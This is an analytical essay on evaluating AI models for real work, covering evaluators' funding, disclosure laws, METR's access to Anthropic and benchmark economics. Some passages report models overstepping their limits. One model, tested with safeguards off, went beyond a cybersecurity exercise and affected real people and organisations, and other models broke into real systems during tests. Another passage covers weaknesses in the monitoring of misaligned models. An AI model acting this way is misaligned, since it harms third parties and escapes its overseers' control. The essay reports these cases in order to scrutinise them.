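Cost should also not be much of an obstacle, at least for the largest companies. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, so at the July budget of $150 per project for Fable 5, a full run would cost at most $36,000 in computing. Three graders who each spend 11 minutes on every project would need 132 hours in total, which adds $13,200 at an assumed $100 an hour. The total would be about $49,000, not counting the work of building the test and organising the graders.

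The pace of releases is a more serious problem. Google released four models in seven weeks, and detailed results for one model can be out of date by the time people read them. A developer could run the full test once for each generation and a smaller sample for each update. That would leave some uncertainty about the newest model, but employers would still learn which kinds of work the model family does badly.

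### What the transparency index measures

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The December 2025 edition rated 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is worth one point, which a company gets only if it has disclosed a particular fact.

The marking is fairly strict. One question in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* asks for the five largest sources of training data from users of Google's own products. Google answered with a general description of its training data and got no point.

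The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14. The large frontier developers were in the middle. Part of the fall is probably due to changes in the index, since the researchers added indicators and rated DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time.

The index's total score is a poor guide to how well a company reports its models' abilities. Most of the indicators concern other subjects, such as training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. A company could lose dozens of points by keeping its data secret and still report its test results very well. The index also rewards disclosure whatever it reveals, so a developer that reports a badly designed test can earn the same point as one that reports a good test.

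### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report with each new model that covers facts such as its intended uses and the restrictions on them. They don't have to show that the model performs well at those uses. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

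New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditors will probably examine how a company manages severe risks, and are unlikely to check whether its model can do work such as preparing accounts.

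The European Union comes closest to requiring evidence on ordinary work. Under Article 53 of its AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build products on it enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A company that makes accounting software could reasonably want to know how often the model miscalculates tax. But the Act doesn't require tests for particular occupations, and it requires providers to give this information to those companies, not the public.

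The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet their obligations. Its transparency chapter has a standard form for documenting a model. The safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires evaluations of four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers send a full report to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where this helps assess or reduce those risks.

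None of these laws requires a developer to publish how well its model does ordinary work. AI research is a partial exception, because developers test whether models could speed up their own improvement. Those tests give AI researchers and some software engineers an unusually detailed picture of how models perform in their jobs. Biologists learn something from the tests for weapons risks, as the bacteriophage exercise shows. Accountants, nurses and architects depend on whatever developers choose to publish.

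## Who evaluates models from outside, and who pays them?

A third-party evaluator tests models it did not develop. Nonprofits, data companies, ranking sites, research firms, universities, governments and independent writers do this work. It costs money and often requires access that only a developer can give, so many outside evaluators depend in some way on the companies whose models they test.

### Nonprofits

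METR takes no money from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donors such as the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, described an older policy under which METR was open to such donations if none came from senior decision-makers and they made up less than half of its funding.

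Developers give METR free tokens, the units by which they charge for use of their models. METR could probably afford to buy these tokens itself. Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $26.54 per task for Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate, eight attempts at each of METR's 228 earlier tasks would cost about $48,000, though its newer, longer tasks would cost more. But only a developer can grant early access to its unreleased models.

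METR mostly tests software engineering and AI research, because its main concern is whether people could lose control of AI systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they did much worse when they needed strategic judgement. These results are useful to a software company but of little use to an accountant. METR also has an incentive to make AI look powerful, since an organisation that warns about powerful AI probably attracts more attention and donations that way. Its frank notes on the weaknesses of time horizons are decent evidence that it resists this incentive.

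Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more, and those with stated amounts total roughly $50 million. Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million of that, or 96%, including $22.7 million in October 2026.

Epoch AI also sells one-hour calls with its experts, monthly briefings and custom benchmarks. It has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as governments and investment firms. It doesn't publish what each client paid, so outsiders can't tell how much it relies on developers for income. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which gives it a small financial interest in the industry's success. Even so, its tests based on its own staff's work are among the most useful for an employer. Their main finding, that no model met the standard for an employee, was unfavorable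 to the developers among its clients.

The Center for AI Safety does research and advocacy on catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave it several million dollars in 2022 and 2023. The Center's best-known test of work, the Remote Labor Index, relies on a commercial partner, Scale AI, whose research arm runs the human grading. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised Scale AI and xAI for a symbolic salary of one dollar.

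The Center publishes more detail about failures than most evaluators do. When it announced Fable 5's record score, it stated that a client would not accept three of the model's deliverables (a ring, a video and a floor plan) as finished work. It showed them next to the professionals' versions, so readers can judge for themselves.

### How OpenAI paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It doesn't test an ordinary job, but it is the best-known case of a developer paying an outside organization for a test and then using it to advertise its own model. Epoch AI, the outside organization, recruited more than 70 mathematicians to write hundreds of original problems. OpenAI, the developer, commissioned and owns 300 of them.

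Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, when earlier models had scored no more than 2%. At the same time, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work. In January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, called the lack of openness a mistake. He explained that Epoch had agreed not to disclose the partnership until around the time of o3's launch.

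OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. It had promised not to train on them, but only verbally. Epoch then set aside 50 problems for which it would give OpenAI only the questions, so that a model's results on these could be compared with its results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

This is a useful check, but not a very sensitive one. Suppose a model's true success rate is 25% in both groups of problems. With 50 problems in one group and 250 in the other, its two scores could easily differ by up to 13 points by chance. The comparison would expose a model that had memorised hundreds of solutions, but it could miss a smaller advantage. A developer can also benefit without training on the problems, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model.

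In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. That doesn't show that OpenAI had misused the problems, because the released model was not the one from December, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different selection of problems. But people had good reason to be suspicious, because OpenAI had kept its role quiet until it had a record score to announce.

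Epoch AI now commits to disclosing any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. Before accepting a project, it also considers whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It still works for OpenAI, which in 2026 commissioned an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a related set of unsolved problems. That year Epoch also evaluated Google DeepMind's mathematics system on FrontierMath at the company's request. The new policy doesn't address Epoch's dependence on these clients. Readers can now see who the clients are, which is a real improvement, but not the contracts or the sums involved.

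### METR's access to Anthropic

METR has evaluated Anthropic's models with very different amounts of access. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model through the ordinary programming interface on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to measure the upper limit of its ability. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to base this conclusion partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

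METR also reviews the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models' risks are acceptable. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research.

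*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's August report. METR published the review on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced that a METR team would get "employee-like" access. The reviewers did not use that access. They had started under an earlier agreement and read only the internal version of the report.

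Even this limited access changed their assessment, because examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

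Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it and, to its credit, did neither. But an unused veto can still affect what the public learns, because the public sees only the reviews the company allows, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften the text in advance.

The newer arrangement has better terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them.

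METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much that last condition matters. METR had extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

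Outsiders therefore have to take much on trust. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to rivals. But Anthropic also benefits if evidence of dangerous progress stays hidden, and Anthropic itself decides what to redact.

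Two examples show what the public gained anyway. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the second example, Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic put the figure just below two and considered it plausible that the true value was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but most readers would have imagined something well below 1.97.

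Access can also help before an evaluator has found anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models broke into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff collecting material for METR found a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic might have missed it if nobody outside had asked for the files. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

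METR has to keep secrets in return for access. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026), and only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, which they refer to by a codename. This access also makes METR a target for thieves. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

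### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has reported that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Anthropic has thousands of employees, while METR has told the press that it has about 35.

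The financial part of the argument is weaker. Gyges notes that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which Coefficient Giving had funded, and that Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. But Gyges can't show that anyone intended the money to reach METR this way, and $10 million is modest next to the $71 million METR raised in six months. The same objection applies much more strongly to Epoch AI, which gets nearly all its donations directly from Coefficient. Yet Epoch has often ranked OpenAI's models above Anthropic's, so there is little sign that the money affects its results.

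The most serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Anthropic compares METR's team with the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners if it dislikes their findings. METR itself has denied being an auditor or providing meaningful oversight. So far it has criticised Anthropic's evidence repeatedly and in public, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic has tolerated that criticism, and we don't know what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that threatened the release of an important model.

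In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts, so that other scientists can form their own views. That would also make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. The redacted assessment of Anthropic fell well short of this, but readers at least know where the gaps are.

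The argument also applies to tests of ordinary work. If an evaluator reports only that a model passed 60% of insurance tasks, readers have to trust the evaluator's tasks, graders and motives. If the evaluator also publishes some of the insurance claims it used, with the model's answers and grades, an insurance company can check whether it would have graded the answers the same way.

### Companies that sell training data

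Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor pay professionals to produce tasks, answers and rubrics, which AI developers buy to train their models. The three vendors also publish tests of those models. If the best model fails three quarters of a vendor's healthcare tasks, the vendor can also use that result to advertise its healthcare data.

This gives vendors a reason to make every model's score low, by choosing hard tasks or marking strictly, but no obvious reason to favour one developer over another. A vendor might favour its biggest customer, but outsiders can't check this because vendors don't normally publish how much each developer pays. A vendor can also have a reason to favour a developer that owns part of it. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which grades the work of Meta's rivals on the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top places on that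 test, so there is no sign that Scale has skewed the results in Meta's favour.

A vendor's customer could also gain an advantage even if the marking is fair. If a developer has bought healthcare tasks from Surge AI, its model may do better on DAYJOB because it was trained on similar tasks. The same could happen with Parsewave's customers and ShellBench.

But vendors have the experts that other test makers struggle to find and pay. DAYJOB's task writers include a paediatric endocrinologist, a senior portfolio manager and someone who has arranged debt for renewable energy projects. Every task went through three layers of review. A vendor also has a reputation to protect, because developers buy its data only if they trust its standards. If doctors found that its rubrics were wrong, it could lose far more than it gained from a dramatic headline.

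That threat is credible because these tests are largely open. Finley and colleagues released 100 of the 130 original DAYJOB tasks with their rubrics, along with the scaffold and the scripts behind the paper's statistics. Mercor released all of APEX-Agents. Most developers publish much less about their own tests of work. Surge AI asks developers not to train on its tasks, but it can't enforce that.

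Surge AI gives out the other 30 finance tasks on request. It should say which developers have them, for the same reason that Epoch should have disclosed OpenAI's access to FrontierMath. Publishing the scores professionals get on the same tasks would help even more, because it would show how much strict marking contributes to the models' low scores.

### Ranking sites, analysts and software firms

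Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings for free and earns money from subscriptions and private testing. Developers often let it test a model before release so that its results can appear on launch day. It therefore has to stay on good terms with developers, but its services are worth paying for only if buyers believe its rankings. It probably publishes the most useful cost and speed figures of any commercial tester, although it reports far more scores than examples of failed work.

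Vals AI concentrates on professional fields such as law, finance and tax. In February 2025 it compared several legal AI products with lawyers on seven tasks, which is close to the comparison a law firm needs. But the companies chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw their products before publication. LexisNexis did so, and Vals AI disclosed the withdrawal. Tests that depend on the sellers' consent tend to leave out the products that did badly.

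LMArena, which runs the voting site Chatbot Arena, began as a university project in Berkeley. In 2025 it became a company, raised $100 million from investors and started selling evaluation services to developers. Users' votes show which answers people like, but seldom whether the work would satisfy a client. The site also let developers test many versions of a model privately, and Meta tested 27. A company that sells testing to developers has little reason to be strict about such practices unless the public stops trusting its rankings.

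SemiAnalysis makes its money from research and a paid newsletter, so it benefits from strong opinions and an eye-catching test. Kan and colleagues published their latest GDPx results in an article for paying subscribers. They made the tasks with outside data partners, so the incentives of data vendors may affect GDPx too. But SemiAnalysis has criticised the models it ranks first, and it admitted that it had wrongly predicted the Gemini models' decline.

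Zapier can connect its customers' applications to any developer's model, so it has no obvious reason to favor one developer. It does gain if companies come to see AI agents as useful for the kind of work that runs through Zapier, which is the work AutomationBench covers. The test is therefore more relevant to Zapier's customers than to an architect. Companies in other industries could build their own tests. An insurer that built one for claims handling would have a strong reason to make it accurate, because it would bear the cost of mistakes.

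### Universities

University researchers mostly test released models through the same interface as other customers. Public grants, foundations and sometimes AI companies pay for their work. Researchers gain much more from publishing a surprising or widely cited result than from repeating the same test on every new model. This probably helps to explain why academic studies often use the best methods but test the oldest models. The large study by Mertens and colleagues, for example, includes no model from 2026.

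Agents' Last Exam is an exception because developers have kept using it, though they mostly quote only its overall score. A university can build a detailed test and still have little control over how companies report the results.

### Government bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department, so taxpayers fund it. It doesn't need to sell anything to developers, and they give it access that few others get. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The test showed what the model could do if someone got past them, which an ordinary customer can't measure.

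AISI had deliberately allowed internet access during the test, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report in August, and Anthropic added its own analysis in October. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. As a public body, it was right to report an incident that was embarrassing for both itself and the developer. The case shows that an evaluator with deep access needs strict safety rules of its own.

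The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. In 2025 it published detailed comparisons of American models with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and found that DeepSeek's performed worse, including on software engineering. The results may well be right, but the Department of Commerce exists partly to promote American business, so other countries have some reason to want another evaluator to check them.

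Both institutes concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither has prioritized finding out which parts of a bookkeeper's or a nurse's job AI can do, although governments will have to pay for much of the retraining if those jobs change. Governments also rely on outside experts. AISI is among METR's donors, and Epoch AI has advised both the UK science department and the EU's AI Office, so a government and a nonprofit that agree about a model may not have reached that view independently.

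### Reviewers with early access

Some developers let writers and researchers use a model before its launch. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, published a review of Claude Fable 5.2 on the day of its release. Reviews like this are often the first independent accounts of how a model performs on open-ended work.

Mollick gave the model assignments that no benchmark would include. The model turned a small USB keyboard into a game console, and it planned a business that would tell equipment sellers which water and park projects local governments were about to put out to bid. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had submitted it, but Mollick stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business. The model also rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless,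 and the second looked like a children's game. The model fixed such problems in minutes once Mollick pointed them out, but it never detected them itself.

Mollick's description includes details that a score of 65% would leave out, and they would help a teacher or a designer decide how closely to supervise the model. But he tried each assignment only once or a few times and judged the results by himself, so we can't tell from the review how often the model would succeed.

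A reviewer with early access also gets a larger audience than one who has to wait, and the developer chooses who is invited. If it stops inviting harsh critics, launch-day reviews will become more favourable even though every reviewer is honest. A reviewer's specific complaints therefore deserve more weight than general enthusiasm, and reviews by people who paid for the model after launch are worth seeking out.

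### Standards for independence

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it looks for evaluators that are independent and expert in testing frontier models. To be independent, an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally.

Few of the organisations that test models would clearly meet this standard for every developer they grade. Data vendors sell to developers, and so do Epoch AI and several of the ranking sites. METR takes no money from developers, but it couldn't do much of its current work without the access they give it. Accenture, another of Anthropic's chosen evaluators, also earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic may have good answers to this, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its evaluators are independent.

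Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its assessments any conflicts it can't remove. In late 2025, METR and several other evaluators set up the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard covers access, independence and transparency. Former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI doesn't audit companies itself, but it has proposed four levels of assurance so that auditors can report how thorough an audit was and how well it would hold up if the company tried to deceive them.

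These efforts are voluntary and deal mainly with safety. A standard for tests of work could be much simpler. An evaluator would disclose who paid for the test, who saw the tasks and answers beforehand, whether the developer could block or edit the results, and what else the evaluator sells to the companies it grades. None of these facts would help a competitor or a criminal. Under such a standard, OpenAI's role in FrontierMath would have been public from the first day.

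Disclosure still wouldn't give an evaluator the right to keep working after a bad result. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. An evaluator with public funding and a legal right of access would be freer to report results that the company it was examining disliked.

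## Is too little detailed evaluation produced, and what would change that?

By late 2026 there are a great many tests of AI on real work, and several companies make money from them, so any shortage must be in particular kinds of testing. Published test results are what economists call a public good, which they expect private companies to produce too little of. Once somebody publishes how well a model handles insurance claims, for example, every insurer can use the result, including those that didn't help pay for the test.

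### The argument for a shortage

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the argument into a simple model. Society does best if a test maker keeps adding to a test until the last improvement is worth exactly what it costs. A private maker follows the same rule but counts only α, the share of the value that it can collect:

- best for everyone: value of the last improvement = its cost
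- best for the maker: α × value of the last improvement = its cost

Because the maker of a test collects only a share of its value (α is less than 1), it stops adding detail too early. Suppose a test of claims handling costs $100,000 to make and saves 200 insurers $5,000 each on their own trials. The test is worth $1 million in total, but no single insurer would pay for it alone, and a maker that could collect only 5% of the value would lose $50,000.

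Tests that do get made will also be too small. If a test's value grows with the square root of the number of tasks, a maker that collects a fifth of the value will write only one twenty-fifth of the ideal number. A maker that collects 90% will write 81%, a much smaller shortfall. Esposito and Zhang list the real value of this share, α, as an open question, so their model explains why a shortage could exist but not how bad it is.

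The costs are easier to establish. The first two rows of the table come from Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people who build or buy the tasks that developers use to train and test models. The other rows come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which lists what it costs to run published benchmarks.

| What the money buys | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
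| One task from a specialist supplier | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A detailed replica of a complex workplace product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One agent's attempt at PaperBench, which involves reproducing 20 research papers | $9,500 |
| One run of 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks | $40,000 |
| The same comparison with eight runs of everything | $320,000 |

At the suppliers' usual prices, GDPval's 1,320 tasks would cost between $264,000 and $2.6 million. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI spent millions.

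Harder tasks also need experts who are harder to find. Esposito and Zhang use pay data from micro1, a platform that hires professionals to create and check AI training material. The premium people earned over their normal pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. The company benefits from showing that expert labour is scarce, but the direction of the result is plausible.

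Tests of work are also harder to shorten than exams. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing needed for some exam-style benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the best reduction is a factor of about 2 to 3.5, because each task is a long job with its own chances to go wrong. Better marking can also cost more than the work being marked. On PaperBench, running OpenAI's o1 model as the agent cost about $8,000, and using it as the judge would have cost about $16,600.

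### How quickly tests expire

A result loses much of its value when the next model comes out, and the test itself loses value through saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the margin of error, and turned the ratio into an index:

saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (first score − fifth score) / standard error of the difference

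An index near 1 means the test can't separate the top five models. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was already 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old, and only 54.5% among those older than five.

"Nearly half" is a rough figure because it depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of tasks in each test with its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. If a test has 400 tasks and the top model scores 90% and the fifth 85%, their method treats it as having 20 tasks and gives an index of 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 tasks, the index would be 0.01. When they tried the ordinary calculation, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category.

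Most of these benchmarks also resemble exams more than jobs. Tests of work don't necessarily stay difficult for longer, since models matched GDPval's professionals within months. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones.

Keeping results current is expensive even if the test remains usable. A full run of the Remote Labor Index would cost roughly $49,000 at July's budget for Claude Fable 5, so testing 30 new models a year would cost about $1.5 million. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough, timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year. It adds that a new ability soon becomes much cheaper to use. If a government waits for the cheaper version before testing,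 millions of people may already have it.

### Keeping the answer private

A company that tests models on its own work has little reason to tell its competitors which one did best. The opinion piece *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* (Wang, 2026) calls in-house evaluation "the new competitive differentiator". Developers also seem to value secrecy, since suppliers charge four to five times as much for tasks that no other developer can buy, according to Barber and Denain.

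The result is a lot of duplicated work. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run the same benchmark on some of the same models, then publishing only a percentage score, which the others can't build on. Esposito and Zhang make the same complaint about companies that review AI output in-house.

Even a large company may not be able to test everything itself. Hudson (2026), writing from inside the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, explains in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* that before a bank can try a model on internal work, the model has to pass security checks and the supplier has to agree to rules on data. Hudson therefore combined 452 public benchmarks into scores for different banking activities.

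This is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist, but it gives little weight to specialised tests. Hudson weights each benchmark by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how well the benchmark separates the top models, how many recent models have a score on it, and how new those models are. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054. An excellent compliance test that few developers report would hardly affect the bank's scores, so its maker would get little attention.

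### The argument against

The market seems to be producing plenty of tests. Developers need tasks to train on, and The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Barber and Denain found that demand was growing quickly for tasks based on office work, such as expense reports and spreadsheets. Data vendors publish tests to advertise their experts, and buyers pay ranking firms for advice.

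The publicity from a free test can bring its maker enough customers or funding to cover the cost of making it. *Own Your Intelligence*, a guide from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, tells AI companies that buyers increasingly choose suppliers based on published research and benchmarks. *VERA-MH (2026)*, which presents a test of AI in mental health, also describes benchmarks as a way to attract publicity and funding, but warns that a company may release a test alongside a model it has optimised for that test.

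So α may be much larger than the simple story about insurers suggests. But the work these companies are paid for is not quite what employers need. One supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for training tasks outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Most of the money therefore pays for tasks whose results the public never sees.

Training also needs tasks of a particular difficulty. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, and one researcher suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised cares most about the improvement from 70% to 99%. Developers presumably still want reliable models, but choosing training tasks this way gives them little reason to pay for precise measurements in that range.

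### Which work do the tests cover?

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. They used GPT-5 to match a sample of the tasks to occupations and skills in O*NET, and people checked 90 of the matches. Computing and mathematics dominated the tasks but account for only 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the tasks, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and law 0.3%, even though at least 70% of the work in each of these three fields is digital.

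Counting tasks exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because one programming benchmark can contain thousands of similar problems. GDPval has only 220 public tasks, but no benchmark in the study covered more fields. The study also leaves out APEX-Agents, which tests corporate lawyers' work, and tests from later in 2026 such as DAYJOB. Law is probably better covered now, but management may not be.

Tests can also cover very little of an occupation. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines (2026)* reports a score of 0.88 for economists, based on 114 questions, but those questions involve only 2 of the 10 work activities that the study considers relevant to the job. For purchasing coordinators, the questions involve only 1 of 10. Someone who saw only the scores might think that AI could do most of both jobs.

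The public sector has the most systematic review. For *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (January 2026), Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues searched for papers on benchmarks for AI agents and found 1,312. Drawing on the literature on public administration, they decided that a useful test should follow a process made of connected steps, use realistic tasks, cover work specific to the public sector, and report both cost and fairness, meaning whether the agent treats different groups of people equally well. They labelled 54 papers themselves, used those to refine the instructions for an open AI model, and then had the model label the papers.

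No benchmark met every criterion. Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness, while 77.6% reported neither. Just eight benchmarks tested a connected process specific to the public sector, in areas such as courts, logistics and climate finance.

A test can be useful to a tax office without meeting all these criteria, so the first finding is less serious than it sounds. The count of eight papers is more worrying, but it is uncertain. The AI model labelled 27% of the checked papers as process-based, compared with 9% for the human experts, which would make the count too high. It labelled 15% as public-sector, compared with the experts' 24%, which would make the count too low. Even three times as many papers would be very few for a sector that includes benefits, planning, policing and tax.

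Language coverage is also limited. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 44 were only in English, even though the researchers had looked for multilingual ones. Coverage by country is harder to judge because Wang and colleagues, Hudson and the business study all classify work with the American O*NET. A task that exists only under Brazilian labour law wouldn't appear as a gap in these surveys.

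### A narrower shortage

Some people argue that there are enough leaderboards but too little failure analysis, repeated testing and evaluation of work in low-profit occupations. They are mostly right, though each part of their argument needs some correction.

Repeated testing used to be rare and is still expensive. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test on which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on one attempt to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. The nine-benchmark comparison stopped adding new models so that its team could work on reliability. But some of the best recent tests do repeat their tasks. DAYJOB runs each one five times, ShellBench three and METR usually eight. Repetition is still rare on tests that need human graders, such as the Remote Labor Index.

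Failure analysis is scarcer than rankings because someone who knows the job has to read the work and explain what went wrong, whereas a ranking needs only a score for each model. DAYJOB and the Remote Labor Index include good examples of failure analysis, but launch posts seldom do.

Low profits explain only some of the gaps in coverage. *JobBench (2026)* criticises GDPval and the Remote Labor Index for choosing work mainly by its economic value. Wang and colleagues found little testing of personal care, which is badly paid, but also little testing of management, which is very well paid. Their explanation is that researchers prefer convenient tasks, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. I find that more convincing than profit alone. More money would help with testing care work, but testing management also requires working out how to grade it.

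### Public or pooled funding

Taxpayers could pay for tests directly, or developers could pay into a fund that they don't control. Esposito and Zhang want public institutes to maintain tests across many fields, as national laboratories maintain standards of measurement. The cost looks manageable. Building 100 tasks for each of 100 occupations, at $2,000 a task, would cost $20 million, about 2% of what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on training environments. Running the tests and replacing old tasks would add to the cost every year.

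In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that grades models on data available only through the programme (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers would no longer choose who checks their safety claims.

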